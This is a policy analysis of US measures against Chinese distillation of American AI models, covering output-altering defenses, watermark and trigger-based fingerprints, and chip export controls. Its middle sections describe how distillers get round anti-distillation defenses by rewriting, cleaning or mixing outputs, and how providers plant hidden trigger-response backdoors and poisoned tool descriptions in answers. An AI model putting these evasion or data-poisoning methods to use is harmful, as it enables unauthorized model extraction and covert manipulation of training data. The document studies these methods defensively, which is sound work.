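The Kratsios memo of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4) commits the administration to helping with these defenses. According to Just Security, the government will tell American AI companies what it knows about distillation campaigns, including who is behind them and how they operate. It will also help the companies coordinate and work with them on best practices. Intelligence agencies may be able to identify the lab behind a shell company or a group of servers when a provider can see only the traffic.

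Tom Uren, the Lawfare columnist who later argued that Washington cannot beat the resellers, called the promised actions reasonable in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026). He expected them to make some difference but not to stop distillation, because Chinese labs have so much to gain from getting around them. He compared the plan to the measures Washington had used without success during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. His forecast has held up so far, since the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured began the month after the memo. The sharpest reported improvements since then came from the companies' own engineering.

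Helping companies share information may be the government's most useful contribution, and such sharing is also the best reply to the haystack objection. Chan himself told SecurityWeek that coordination among American labs could help and that the government could support it. By the formula for false alarms, 15 percent of flags are correct when only 0.02 percent of requests belong to a campaign, as in the Zhipu example. If Google told OpenAI which network addresses a campaign had used, OpenAI could run the same classifier on requests from those addresses alone. If one in five of those requests belonged to the campaign, 99.6 percent of the flags would be correct.

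OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI, like Anthropic, also shares technical indicators with other providers, Webindia123 reports. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg found in April 2026 that sharing about distillation remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Because the three companies compete, exchanging information about their customers can draw antitrust scrutiny.

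Just Security argues that narrow sharing of security information would probably be legal. Courts would apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits of an arrangement against the harm to competition. But they would have to judge each case separately, and cautious company lawyers will slow sharing in the meantime. An agreement to refuse the same customers would be riskier than sharing a list of suspicious addresses, because it would look more like a boycott.

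The government has solved a similar problem for cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to sharing legitimate cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote a protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, has asked the two agencies for a comparable statement on distillation, and the article proposes that Congress follow with a law. These steps would cost the US government almost nothing and would not require China's cooperation. The House committee's bill would create a confidential channel between companies and the government but does not address sharing among companies.

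The US government could also require identity checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal covered rented computing on which customers run their own software, so it would have to be broader to cover people who only send questions to a model. A common requirement would keep strict providers from losing customers to lax American competitors. It would also add paperwork for cloud companies, which already object to the compliance burden of the House bill.

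Compulsory checks would not keep determined distillers out, since some sellers specialize in getting accounts through them. They would raise the price of each account, and how much that matters depends on how quickly providers ban the accounts. If the checks added $50 to the price of a working account, replacing a pool of 5,000, about the size of one that Alibaba used, would cost an extra $250,000. If Anthropic banned the whole pool once a week, the extra cost over a three-month campaign would be about $3.3 million, roughly a tenth of the estimated list price of everything Alibaba took from Claude. Daily bans would raise the extra cost to $23 million.

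## Altering outputs so that they teach less

When a provider bans an account, the distiller learns at once that it needs a new one. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommend that a provider that is confident a request is malicious keep answering but subtly alter the answers without telling the user, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese*. MeriTalk lists this among three immediate steps, alongside better detection and wider sharing of intelligence. A lab that trained on the altered answers would be paying for a worse model. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as countermeasures improve, Axios reported.

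At least one company had already tried something similar. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of fake software tools to some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions could learn to call tools that don't exist.

Providers sometimes flag honest customers by mistake, so an altered answer has to stay correct and readable. It also has to look normal to the distiller. The agencies write that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", and that their software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

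### Nine defenses against a simple copier

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine ways of altering outputs, using two ratios. For a test on which a model scores $S$, they are

$$E = \frac{S(\text{student, defended})}{S(\text{student, undefended})}, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{S(\text{teacher, defended})}{S(\text{teacher, undefended})}$$

$E$ is the share of its score that the student keeps when it trains on altered answers. $C$ is the share of the teacher's score that customers lose. A good defense would push $E$ well below 1 and keep $C$ near 0.

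Jiang used Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, coding and general instructions, applied one defense at a time to them, and trained a new copy of the student on each result. The copying method was as simple as possible, with each question asked once and the student trained on whatever answer came back. The table shows the strongest version of each defense. Mathematics and coding scores are percentages, and conversation scores run from 1 to 10. The last column shows the teacher's mathematics score under each defense, calculated by applying the reported losses to its normal score.

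| Defense | Student: mathematics | Student: coding | Student: conversation | Teacher: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

Testing each of the nine defenses on three tests gives 27 values of $E$. Only the mathematics score after Jiang removed the teacher's working fell below 0.93. Jiang concludes that defenses of this kind are generally insufficient, because answers that are useful to customers are also useful for training a student model.

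Even the one apparent success is doubtful. Deleting the working from a solution shouldn't change the final answer, yet the teacher's score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 percent. The filter probably damaged or deleted many of the answers too. If so, the student did badly partly because it trained on broken data.

The failures are also less conclusive than they look, because Jiang's ten experiments do not include the student before distillation, and this student was already capable. If it had started at 65 percent in mathematics, a defense that erased everything it learned from the teacher would still have given an $E$ of 0.96. The coding results probably matter most for the dispute with China, because coding is what Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted from Claude. Student coding scores stayed between 89.0 and 93.9 percent under all nine defenses.

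### Removing the most useful sentences

OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold most of their models' reasoning by returning summaries. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) propose deleting only a few influential sentences from the reasoning trace. Their method relies on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. The model keeps drawing on some sentences long after writing them. In many of these, it is planning its next step or expressing doubt about its last one, not calculating.

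The provider runs each finished trace through the teacher once more to score its sentences by this measure. It then deletes up to a set number of sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, followed by plans and self-checks. It keeps the problem statement and the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy does not change. Students trained on the shortened traces did worse, and generally lost more accuracy as more sentences were deleted.

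The deletions also became easier to notice. On competition mathematics, a language model rated the original traces 4.62 for fluency and completeness, compared with 4.34 after five sentences were removed and 2.56 after 30 were removed. On grade-school problems, which need less reasoning, removing 30 sentences lowered the rating from 4.89 to 1.06. A customer reading such a trace would get the right answer with almost no explanation.

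### Rewriting the reasoning

A provider can instead have another model rewrite the whole trace. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, searched automatically for the best instruction to give the rewriter. They used a language model to generate several instructions, rewrote traces with each, and trained small student models on the results to test how much accuracy the students lost. They then fed these scores back to the model that generated the instructions, had it produce new ones, and repeated the cycle.

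The results look far better than Jiang's. Student accuracy dropped by up to 61.3 percent, to below 20 percent on both grade-school and competition mathematics. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on the easier problems and 22 percent on the harder ones. Checking final answers would not expose the defense, since the defense leaves correct answers unchanged. When the team paraphrased the rewritten traces with an older program before training, the students did even worse.

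However, the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion. The larger model raised the teacher's scores by correcting its mistakes. Anthropic has no model 17 times the size of its best one to rewrite every suspicious answer. A smaller rewriter would cost less to run, but it might introduce errors into answers it could not have produced itself. Rewriting also delays the answer, which a distiller could notice.

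### Changing style or word choice

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, avoid the second model by changing how the teacher writes in the first place. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the current token as a long list of numbers called an activation. The two researchers had their teacher, Gemma 3 12B, solve 200 problems normally and then again in an unusual style. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to the style. To write in that style later, the provider changes each activation $x$ in a chosen layer to

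$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\lVert x\rVert\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the style direction scaled to length 1, $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the change is a tenth as long as the activation itself. This adds almost no computation, and the provider can switch styles from one request to the next so that a distiller has no single pattern to look for.

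The four styles were informal notes, irrelevant digressions, false starts that the model later corrects, and dense jargon. Mixed together, they lowered the mathematics accuracy of four student models by about 6 to 12 percent. Digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy on grade-school problems by up to 32 percent. The effect was much weaker on multiple-choice questions.

A lab could escape this defense by rewriting the altered answers or by mixing them with unaltered ones. Rewriting the answers into plain prose with a capable language model restored their training value, and answers with digressions, false starts or jargon became easier to learn from than before. The defense also needs very good detection. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered only half of the training answers, the student did about as well as if they had altered none, and the damage became pronounced only at 75 percent.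 A lab could easily keep the altered share below that level by mixing Claude's altered answers with logs of ordinary users' conversations bought from a reseller.

Antidistillation sampling, the method that other researchers have tested most, changes how the teacher picks each token. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student to estimate which tokens would make a student worse, and raises their probability before the teacher picks. The stand-in may differ a good deal from the real student, and the altered text tends to contain repetition and nonsense. In the settings Libon and colleagues studied, a 20 percent loss of accuracy for the teacher came with a loss of about 40 percent for the student.

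Nobody has shown how these effects would carry over to a model the size of Kimi K3. Ma and colleagues found that rewritten traces harmed more capable students more, whereas Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that altered style harmed a strong student, Qwen3-8B, less than most. No student in either set of anti-distillation tests had more than 8 billion parameters.

### What reinforcement learning repairs

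Most of these tests measure the student immediately after it has imitated the teacher. A serious lab would then train it by reinforcement learning, and Javaheri and colleagues found that this can undo most of the damage. They applied antidistillation sampling to a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent. Students trained on the altered answers did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with one trained on clean answers. They also did better than a student trained only by reinforcement learning, so the altered answers were still worth collecting.

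Only the strongest setting caused lasting harm, but it also cost the model 86 percent of its accuracy, and no provider could sell such a model. Javaheri and colleagues consider even a 10 percent loss too much for a commercial product.

Reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to build on, and flawed reasoning can be good enough to produce them.

The team also tested the summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 give customers in place of full reasoning. A weak model could expand them into approximate reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on these traces did about as well as those trained on the original reasoning of Claude and GPT. The researchers had no original Gemini traces for comparison. They told all three companies about the results before publishing.

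Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics and expanded the summaries before using them, so their result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that exact reasoning generally teaches cybersecurity skills better than summaries do.

The same reservation applies to the more promising defenses. Ma and colleagues and Ngo and Chattopadhyay all measured their student models after imitation alone, so their results do not show how much harm would remain after reinforcement learning. The harm to a careful lab is limited in any case, because if altered answers make its model worse, it can discard them and use reinforcement learning by itself. It then loses only the money and time it spent on the data and the improvement the teacher would have added, which was between 0.5 and 6.8 points in the earlier experiments on small models.

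Javaheri and colleagues argue that defenses should work across many related requests. A mathematician and a distiller may both ask for the same proof, and removing steps from it hurts both. Hartman and colleagues mention a proposal by Diao and colleagues that takes this approach by coordinating the random choices in a model's answers, so that similar questions from different accounts get related replies. Each customer sees a normal answer, but a lab that pools answers from thousands of accounts gets less varied data than that many answers would normally provide.

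### What counts as breaking a defense

Researchers disagree about these defenses partly because they make different assumptions about what the distiller will do. "Antidistillation Sampling" tested its defense against a distiller who trains on the raw output. Libon and colleagues used the same models and 5,231 mathematics problems, but let the distiller clean up the text before training. Removing repeated passages alone raised the student's accuracy well above the level in the original tests, without more queries to the teacher.

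They also set separate limits on how many queries the distiller can make and how many distinct prompts it has, because repeating a question costs only the price of another answer, while writing good new questions takes skilled work. A distiller with many queries but few prompts can repeat each prompt and keep the best reply.

Even basic measurements vary between teams. Libon and colleagues report that the teacher still solved at least 70 percent of grade-school problems under antidistillation sampling, while Hartman and colleagues report 38.6 percent for the same teacher at a similar strength. The difference may come from how each team generated and scored the answers, but it is large enough to change whether the defense looks usable.

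Ngo and Chattopadhyay concede that a lab can largely undo their method by rewriting the outputs with a capable model, but they still value it as a cheap deterrent because the lab has to pay for the rewriting. A lab that doesn't notice the alteration may also waste a training run. Libon and colleagues worry that officials and lawyers will mistake such partial protection for real security. They suggest that a defense whose benefits are exaggerated could be worse than none, because it would discourage investment in better ones.

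The cost of rewriting outputs might discourage a university group, but it would not stop Alibaba. Having Claude Opus 4.6 read and rewrite 4 billion tokens, the amount Epoch AI considers enough to distill R1, would cost about $120,000 at list price. Rewriting the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken would cost $3 million. Ngo and Chattopadhyay got good results from an open-weight rewriter with 14 billion parameters, which would be far cheaper to run.

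Altering outputs can succeed without stopping distillation if it makes distillation more expensive than the alternatives or delays a model by months. A defense that only forces the distiller to add a cheap cleaning step does neither. Such a defense may still be worth using on accounts that a provider would otherwise ban, since the operator of a banned account just opens another. But Washington has little reason, based on the published experiments, to expect that altered answers alone would change what Chinese labs can build.

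### Fingerprints as evidence

A provider can also mark its answers so that a model trained on them carries a detectable trace. This could help prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer et al., 2026) builds on a watermark that uses a secret key. At each step, the key and the last two tokens select a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the teacher slightly favors the tokens on it. The text looks ordinary to anyone without the key, but a student trained on it picks up a weak version of the same preference.

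To test a suspect model, the provider gives it $n$ passages and measures how often its next token is green. An unrelated model should average one half. If the suspect's average is $g$, the chance that an unrelated model would score at least that high is no more than

$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}$$

Suppose the suspect picks green tokens 52 percent of the time. With 1,000 passages, $p$ is 0.45, which is no evidence. With 10,000 it is about 0.0003, and with 17,300 it is one in a million. A weak fingerprint can therefore provide strong evidence if the provider can run enough tests. Testing is easiest with open-weight models such as Kimi and GLM, because anyone who has the key can download the model and read its probabilities directly.

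Xu and colleagues improve on the basic watermark by concentrating on green tokens that a student is likely to absorb. Their version lowered $p$ from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy on grade-school mathematics. That is still too weak to support an accusation against a company, because officials who tested 12 innocent models at that threshold would have an 11 percent chance of wrongly implicating at least one.

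The fingerprint also fades when only part of the student's training data carries it, which is likely if a provider marks only suspicious traffic. The team tested such mixtures with a mark so strong that the teacher solved 52 percent of the problems. Ma and colleagues measured about 89 percent for the same teacher without a mark.

Ma and colleagues tested a different kind of mark that officials might find easier to understand. The rewriter plants an arbitrary association between a trigger and a response in 10 percent of the traces. The provider later gives the suspect model the trigger and checks for the response. With 20 queries, the test identified students trained on marked traces 99 to 100 percent of the time and wrongly identified other models at most 2 percent of the time. Several results showed no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent. The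 mark survived simple filtering and paraphrasing. It is less clear whether it would survive the kind of capable rewriting model that defeated altered styles.

In a sanctions case, a fingerprint could link a provider's logs to a finished model. A strong match would have supported Kratsios's charge that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5, but only if Anthropic had marked Fable's answers before Moonshot collected them.

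A match would not show how the lab got the answers. The lab might have bought them from a reseller or found them in public datasets, which would be a different offense or no offense at all. Providers could narrow down the source by using a separate key for each suspected group of accounts, so that a match would point to traffic from one group. They would have to correct for testing many keys, because each additional test adds another chance of a false match. A match also would not show how much the answers improved the model or who at the company approved their use, both of which could matter to officials deciding on a penalty.

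The evidence would also have to convince people who distrust American companies. A provider could deposit its keys with a neutral party before the suspect model came out, so nobody could accuse it of choosing a key to fit the result. Independent experts could repeat the test on the published model. Making the key or trigger public would let anyone check the finding, but labs could then search their data for the same mark. The provider would therefore need a new mark for its next case.

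## Limits on chips and rented computing power

Computing power is Washington's strongest lever over Chinese AI as a whole, because American companies design the best AI chips. A Chinese lab needs chips to train a model from scratch, improve it by reinforcement learning and answer customers, so a shortage affects everything it does, whereas safeguards and altered answers limit only what it learns from American models. Chip restrictions are a poor tool against distillation, however, because training on another model's answers takes far less computing power than building the model that learns from them.

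### How little computing distillation takes

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed to train a language model at

$$F \approx 6ND$$

where $F$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Take a student with 32 billion parameters and the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distill R1. The training comes to about $7.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, which dates from 2022, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second on paper and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A single H100 would need about 22 days, and 750 of them would need 43 minutes.

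Even training a model the size of R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, on the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken from Claude would take the same 750 chips only about 21 hours. Anthropic's argument that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips is therefore weak if it refers only to the copying.

The case for limiting computing power is much stronger for the model that does the learning. DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million for V3 assumed $2 per chip-hour, which implies 2.8 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. That would take about five months on 750 chips. Reinforcement learning and daily service to customers require more chip time.

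A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a lab can serve itself, but it does little to stop the spread of an open-weight model. An American cloud company can download Kimi and run it on its own Nvidia chips. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform.

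### The controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration blocked Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explains. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the officials who wrote the early rules underestimated how much a lab could do with large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too heavily on limiting the speed of the connections between chips, which a manufacturer could understate or make adjustable after the sale.

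An update that took effect on 17 November 2023 changed the performance limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. It also required a license to send controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, even at a site outside China. The license requirement was still in force in 2026, according to Mondaq. In December 2024, BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese.

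The Trump administration then loosened the system. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from President Biden's last days in office. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews license applications for some advanced chips. The change made it possible to license sales to China of the H200, which has the H100's processing speed and more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, are still off limits.

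Beijing has also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. Chinese companies could still rent the best Nvidia chips abroad, and ByteDance and Alibaba trained models that way.

### How much computing China rents

Renting was legal because BIS did not regard it as an export. The bureau concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company therefore needed a license to own H100s in Malaysia but not to rent them from a Malaysian company.

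This loophole drew more attention after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026 US officials were mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign computing makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

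If these estimates are compatible, China's total is equivalent to about 4.3 million H100s in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, so it roughly doubles in a year. This makes it possible to estimate what losing all the rented chips would cost in time. If the total grows by a factor of $g$ each year, losing a share $s$ of it sets the country back by

$$d = 12 \times \frac{-\log(1-s)}{\log g} \text{ months}$$

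With $g = 2$, the loss is about four and a half months at the 2026 share and six and a half months at the 2027 share. These delays apply to the national supply of computing power, not to any particular model. Labs that rent heavily would lose much more, and labs that own their chips might lose almost nothing.

### What the November rule requires

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, just before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

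According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China, and customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

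"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power. The rule counts data centers together if they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites. The wording also suggests that an operator has to add up the computing it provides to all its Chinese customers.

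Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". A data center also needs a license if it bought its chips for other customers and later switches them to Chinese ones.

Under a separate requirement, sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent to these countries will end up with unauthorized users.

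The rule makes several exceptions:

- Sellers do not need the five-country license when the final buyer or user has its headquarters in the United States, but they must report the transaction. The exception does not appear to cover the data-center requirement, so an American cloud company would still need a license to rent large amounts of computing to Alibaba.
- A "commercial recommender" exception presumably covers systems that choose which videos or products to show. It could matter a great deal to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.
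- Some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.
- The data-center requirement leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately from the processor.

The rule's biggest weakness is that it still regulates the movement of chips rather than their rental. An operator that ignores the February deadline risks losing its future supply from Nvidia. That threat is serious for a company that plans to keep growing, but weaker for one that has finished building or earns most of its income from Chinese tenants. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable.

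The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, but the Senate has not. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) directly regulate access to controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

### How many chips the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia often advertises speeds that rely on sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros, but BIS uses the speed without it. On Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

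$$1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

and the largest number of H100s that stays within the threshold is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \right\rfloor = 757$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The table gives the same calculation for newer chips.

| Nvidia chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Most chips allowed without a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
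| B200 | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B200 in a GB200 rack | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 222 |

3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that an Indonesian telecommunications company bought 32 GB200 racks, with 2,304 chips, after the supplier had lined up a Chinese startup, INF Tech, to use them. The order was modest by the standards of OpenAI or xAI, but more than seven times the threshold. Garcia Herrero considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

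The limit is too high to stop distillation. A lab could legally rent 757 H100s and finish either of the training jobs calculated earlier in less than a day. It could also repeat V3's training run in about five months, but training a current flagship model would take far too long.

A Chinese lab might try to rent just under the limit from each of many unconnected operators. Ten such operators could provide more than 7,000 H100s, but large training runs need thousands of chips in constant communication over very fast links, which unconnected sites lack. The rented chips would be better suited to work such as answering customers' queries or generating the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires, and the lab could save its own chips for training.

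### Delays in China and spare capacity in Asia

Moonshot has made the most specific forecast of the rule's effect. It expects that the time between its releases could double from six months to a year. If each major model needs a fixed amount of computing, that implies Moonshot gets at least half of its computing from abroad, more than twice the estimated national share. But the forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all foreign access, and it may keep some if some operators get licenses or stay below the threshold.

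A longer interval between releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as competitive as the last. A lab falls further behind every day until its next release, so its average lag is roughly the lag at release plus half the interval. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about two months earlier. With that lag at release, Moonshot's average lag would be five months if it released a major model every six months, and eight months if it released one every year. The eight-month figure is close to the possible lag of up to nine months in the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Smaller releases between the major ones would reduce the average lag.

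The Business Times gives a shorter delay for Z.ai. GLM-5.5, already late partly because of American safeguards, could slip from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Existing services have until February to get licenses, so the rule can threaten a December launch only if Z.ai was counting on new capacity or operators are dropping Chinese customers early.

Ronit Jain, who runs the computing exchange Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian companies that had rented computing power to Tencent and other Chinese customers now have excess capacity and are trying to sell it in the United States (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The rental price of a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

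That price is still 58 percent higher than a year earlier, and new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so demand is still strong. This helps Washington because operators that can easily replace Chinese tenants have less reason to resist the rule. If American companies take over the capacity, the rule will increase US computing power as well as reduce China's.

### Smuggling and front companies

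The new rule also makes smuggling more attractive, because a company that cannot rent Nvidia chips abroad may try to bring them into China. Stan reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the gray market in Shenzhen. Renting the eight chips it normally holds would cost about $504,000 a year at the November price. At the top gray-market price, the server costs as much as almost seven years of rent, and its buyer must also pay for electricity and do without Nvidia's official support. Few labs could replace a large rented cluster on these terms.

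Well-funded companies may still have obtained a great many chips. The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The published figures measure different things:

- Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China.
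- *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, claims that $10 billion worth of restricted chips are now with Chinese companies and the Chinese military.
- A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in sales to China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told Congress that the company broke no trade laws.

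The Indonesian company paid about $100 million for its 2,304 chips, or $43,000 each. At that price, even the lowest figure, $7 billion, would buy about 160,000 chips, with a combined TPP equal to that of 400,000 H100s. That is two-fifths of the computing power Chinese companies are estimated to rent abroad in 2026. But the two totals could overlap, because part of the $7 billion may have paid for chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers remotely.

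Front companies make smuggling and renting harder to detect. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor on Alibaba's behalf. A seller that checked only the name on the contract would not have found a Chinese customer. Under the new rule, sellers and data centers must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. That should expose ordinary subsidiaries, but a front company may have no formal tie to the Chinese firm that uses the chips.

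### Enforcement by BIS and host countries

The Megaspeed case moved slowly. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department carried in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents visited the company's sites with Singaporean police. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later and after the case had become a public scandal.

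Politics, rather than a lack of investigators, seems to explain the wait, and a larger staff would not fix that. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it held up the listing for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a blowup with China.

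The new rule will also test the capacity of BIS, which has to judge license applications from data centers around the world by February and then find the operators that did not apply. In Malaysia alone, the government has approved 117 data center projects, though not all have Chinese tenants. Senators have proposed requiring Commerce to track AI chips electronically or by other means, which would make unannounced moves easier to spot.

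BIS needs the host country's help to inspect foreign data centers, and Malaysia has so far cooperated. It told the 117 projects to comply with the US rule. It has also advised operators not to host or serve seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Singapore has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia.

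These governments have a lot to lose whether or not they cooperate with the United States. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45 percent of its data center capacity is linked to China. But Malaysia needs Nvidia's chips to keep the rest of the industry growing, so its interests favor cooperation as long as American and other customers can take over that capacity.

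Chinese companies could look for computing elsewhere. ByteDance has data centers in Finland, and the data-center requirement could apply to them too. But most countries are outside the five-country requirement, so an operator there could buy chips without a license and take on Chinese tenants later. That would break the rule, but BIS would have to find out about it. Lawmakers want to add further export controls to the annual defense bill, according to Wen (2026) in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*.

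### What Chinese chips can replace

China's own chips are the most important long-term limit on US leverage. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75 percent below the H100. On that measure, replacing rented computing power equal to 1 million H100s would take between 2.2 million and 4 million Chinese chips. Training would probably take more, because it becomes less efficient as engineers spread the work over more chips.

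The H100 is also an old chip to use as a benchmark. A B300 has 3.4 times the H100's TPP, although part of the gap comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly for running models.

China also struggles to make enough chips. SMIC, its leading contract chipmaker, surprised US officials in 2023 by producing a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone, using a more advanced process than the controls were meant to allow. But SMIC has limited capacity for making advanced chips, and AI chip designers have to compete for it with makers of phone and car chips.

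Huawei is trying to get around this bottleneck by building its own supply chain. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools to use and to copy. SemiAnalysis also believes that Huawei owns and runs several new factories, which could together have more capacity than SMIC within about a year of the analysis, though a new factory can take a long time to produce many working chips.

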